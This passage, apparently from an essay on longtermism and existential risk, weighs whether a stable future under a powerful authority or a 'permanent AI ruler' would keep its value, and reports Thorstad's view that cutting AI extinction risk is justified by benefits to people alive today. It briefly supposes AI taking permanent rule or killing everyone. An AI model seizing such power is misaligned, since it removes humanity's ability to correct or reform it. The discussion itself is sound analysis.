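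But an authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to block any reform. It might be MacAskill and Assadi's world government on a larger scale, or the permanent AI ruler that people were trying to avoid. If the future under it achieved only 1 per cent of the value that the calculation assumes, the 200,000 centuries would shrink to 2,000. Raising that share to 2 per cent would then double the value of surviving. AI also might not bring stability. Several competing powers could each have superintelligent systems that invent new weapons faster than anyone learns to defend against them.

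Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today alone justify them. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million of those people in expectation, however long civilisation then lasted.
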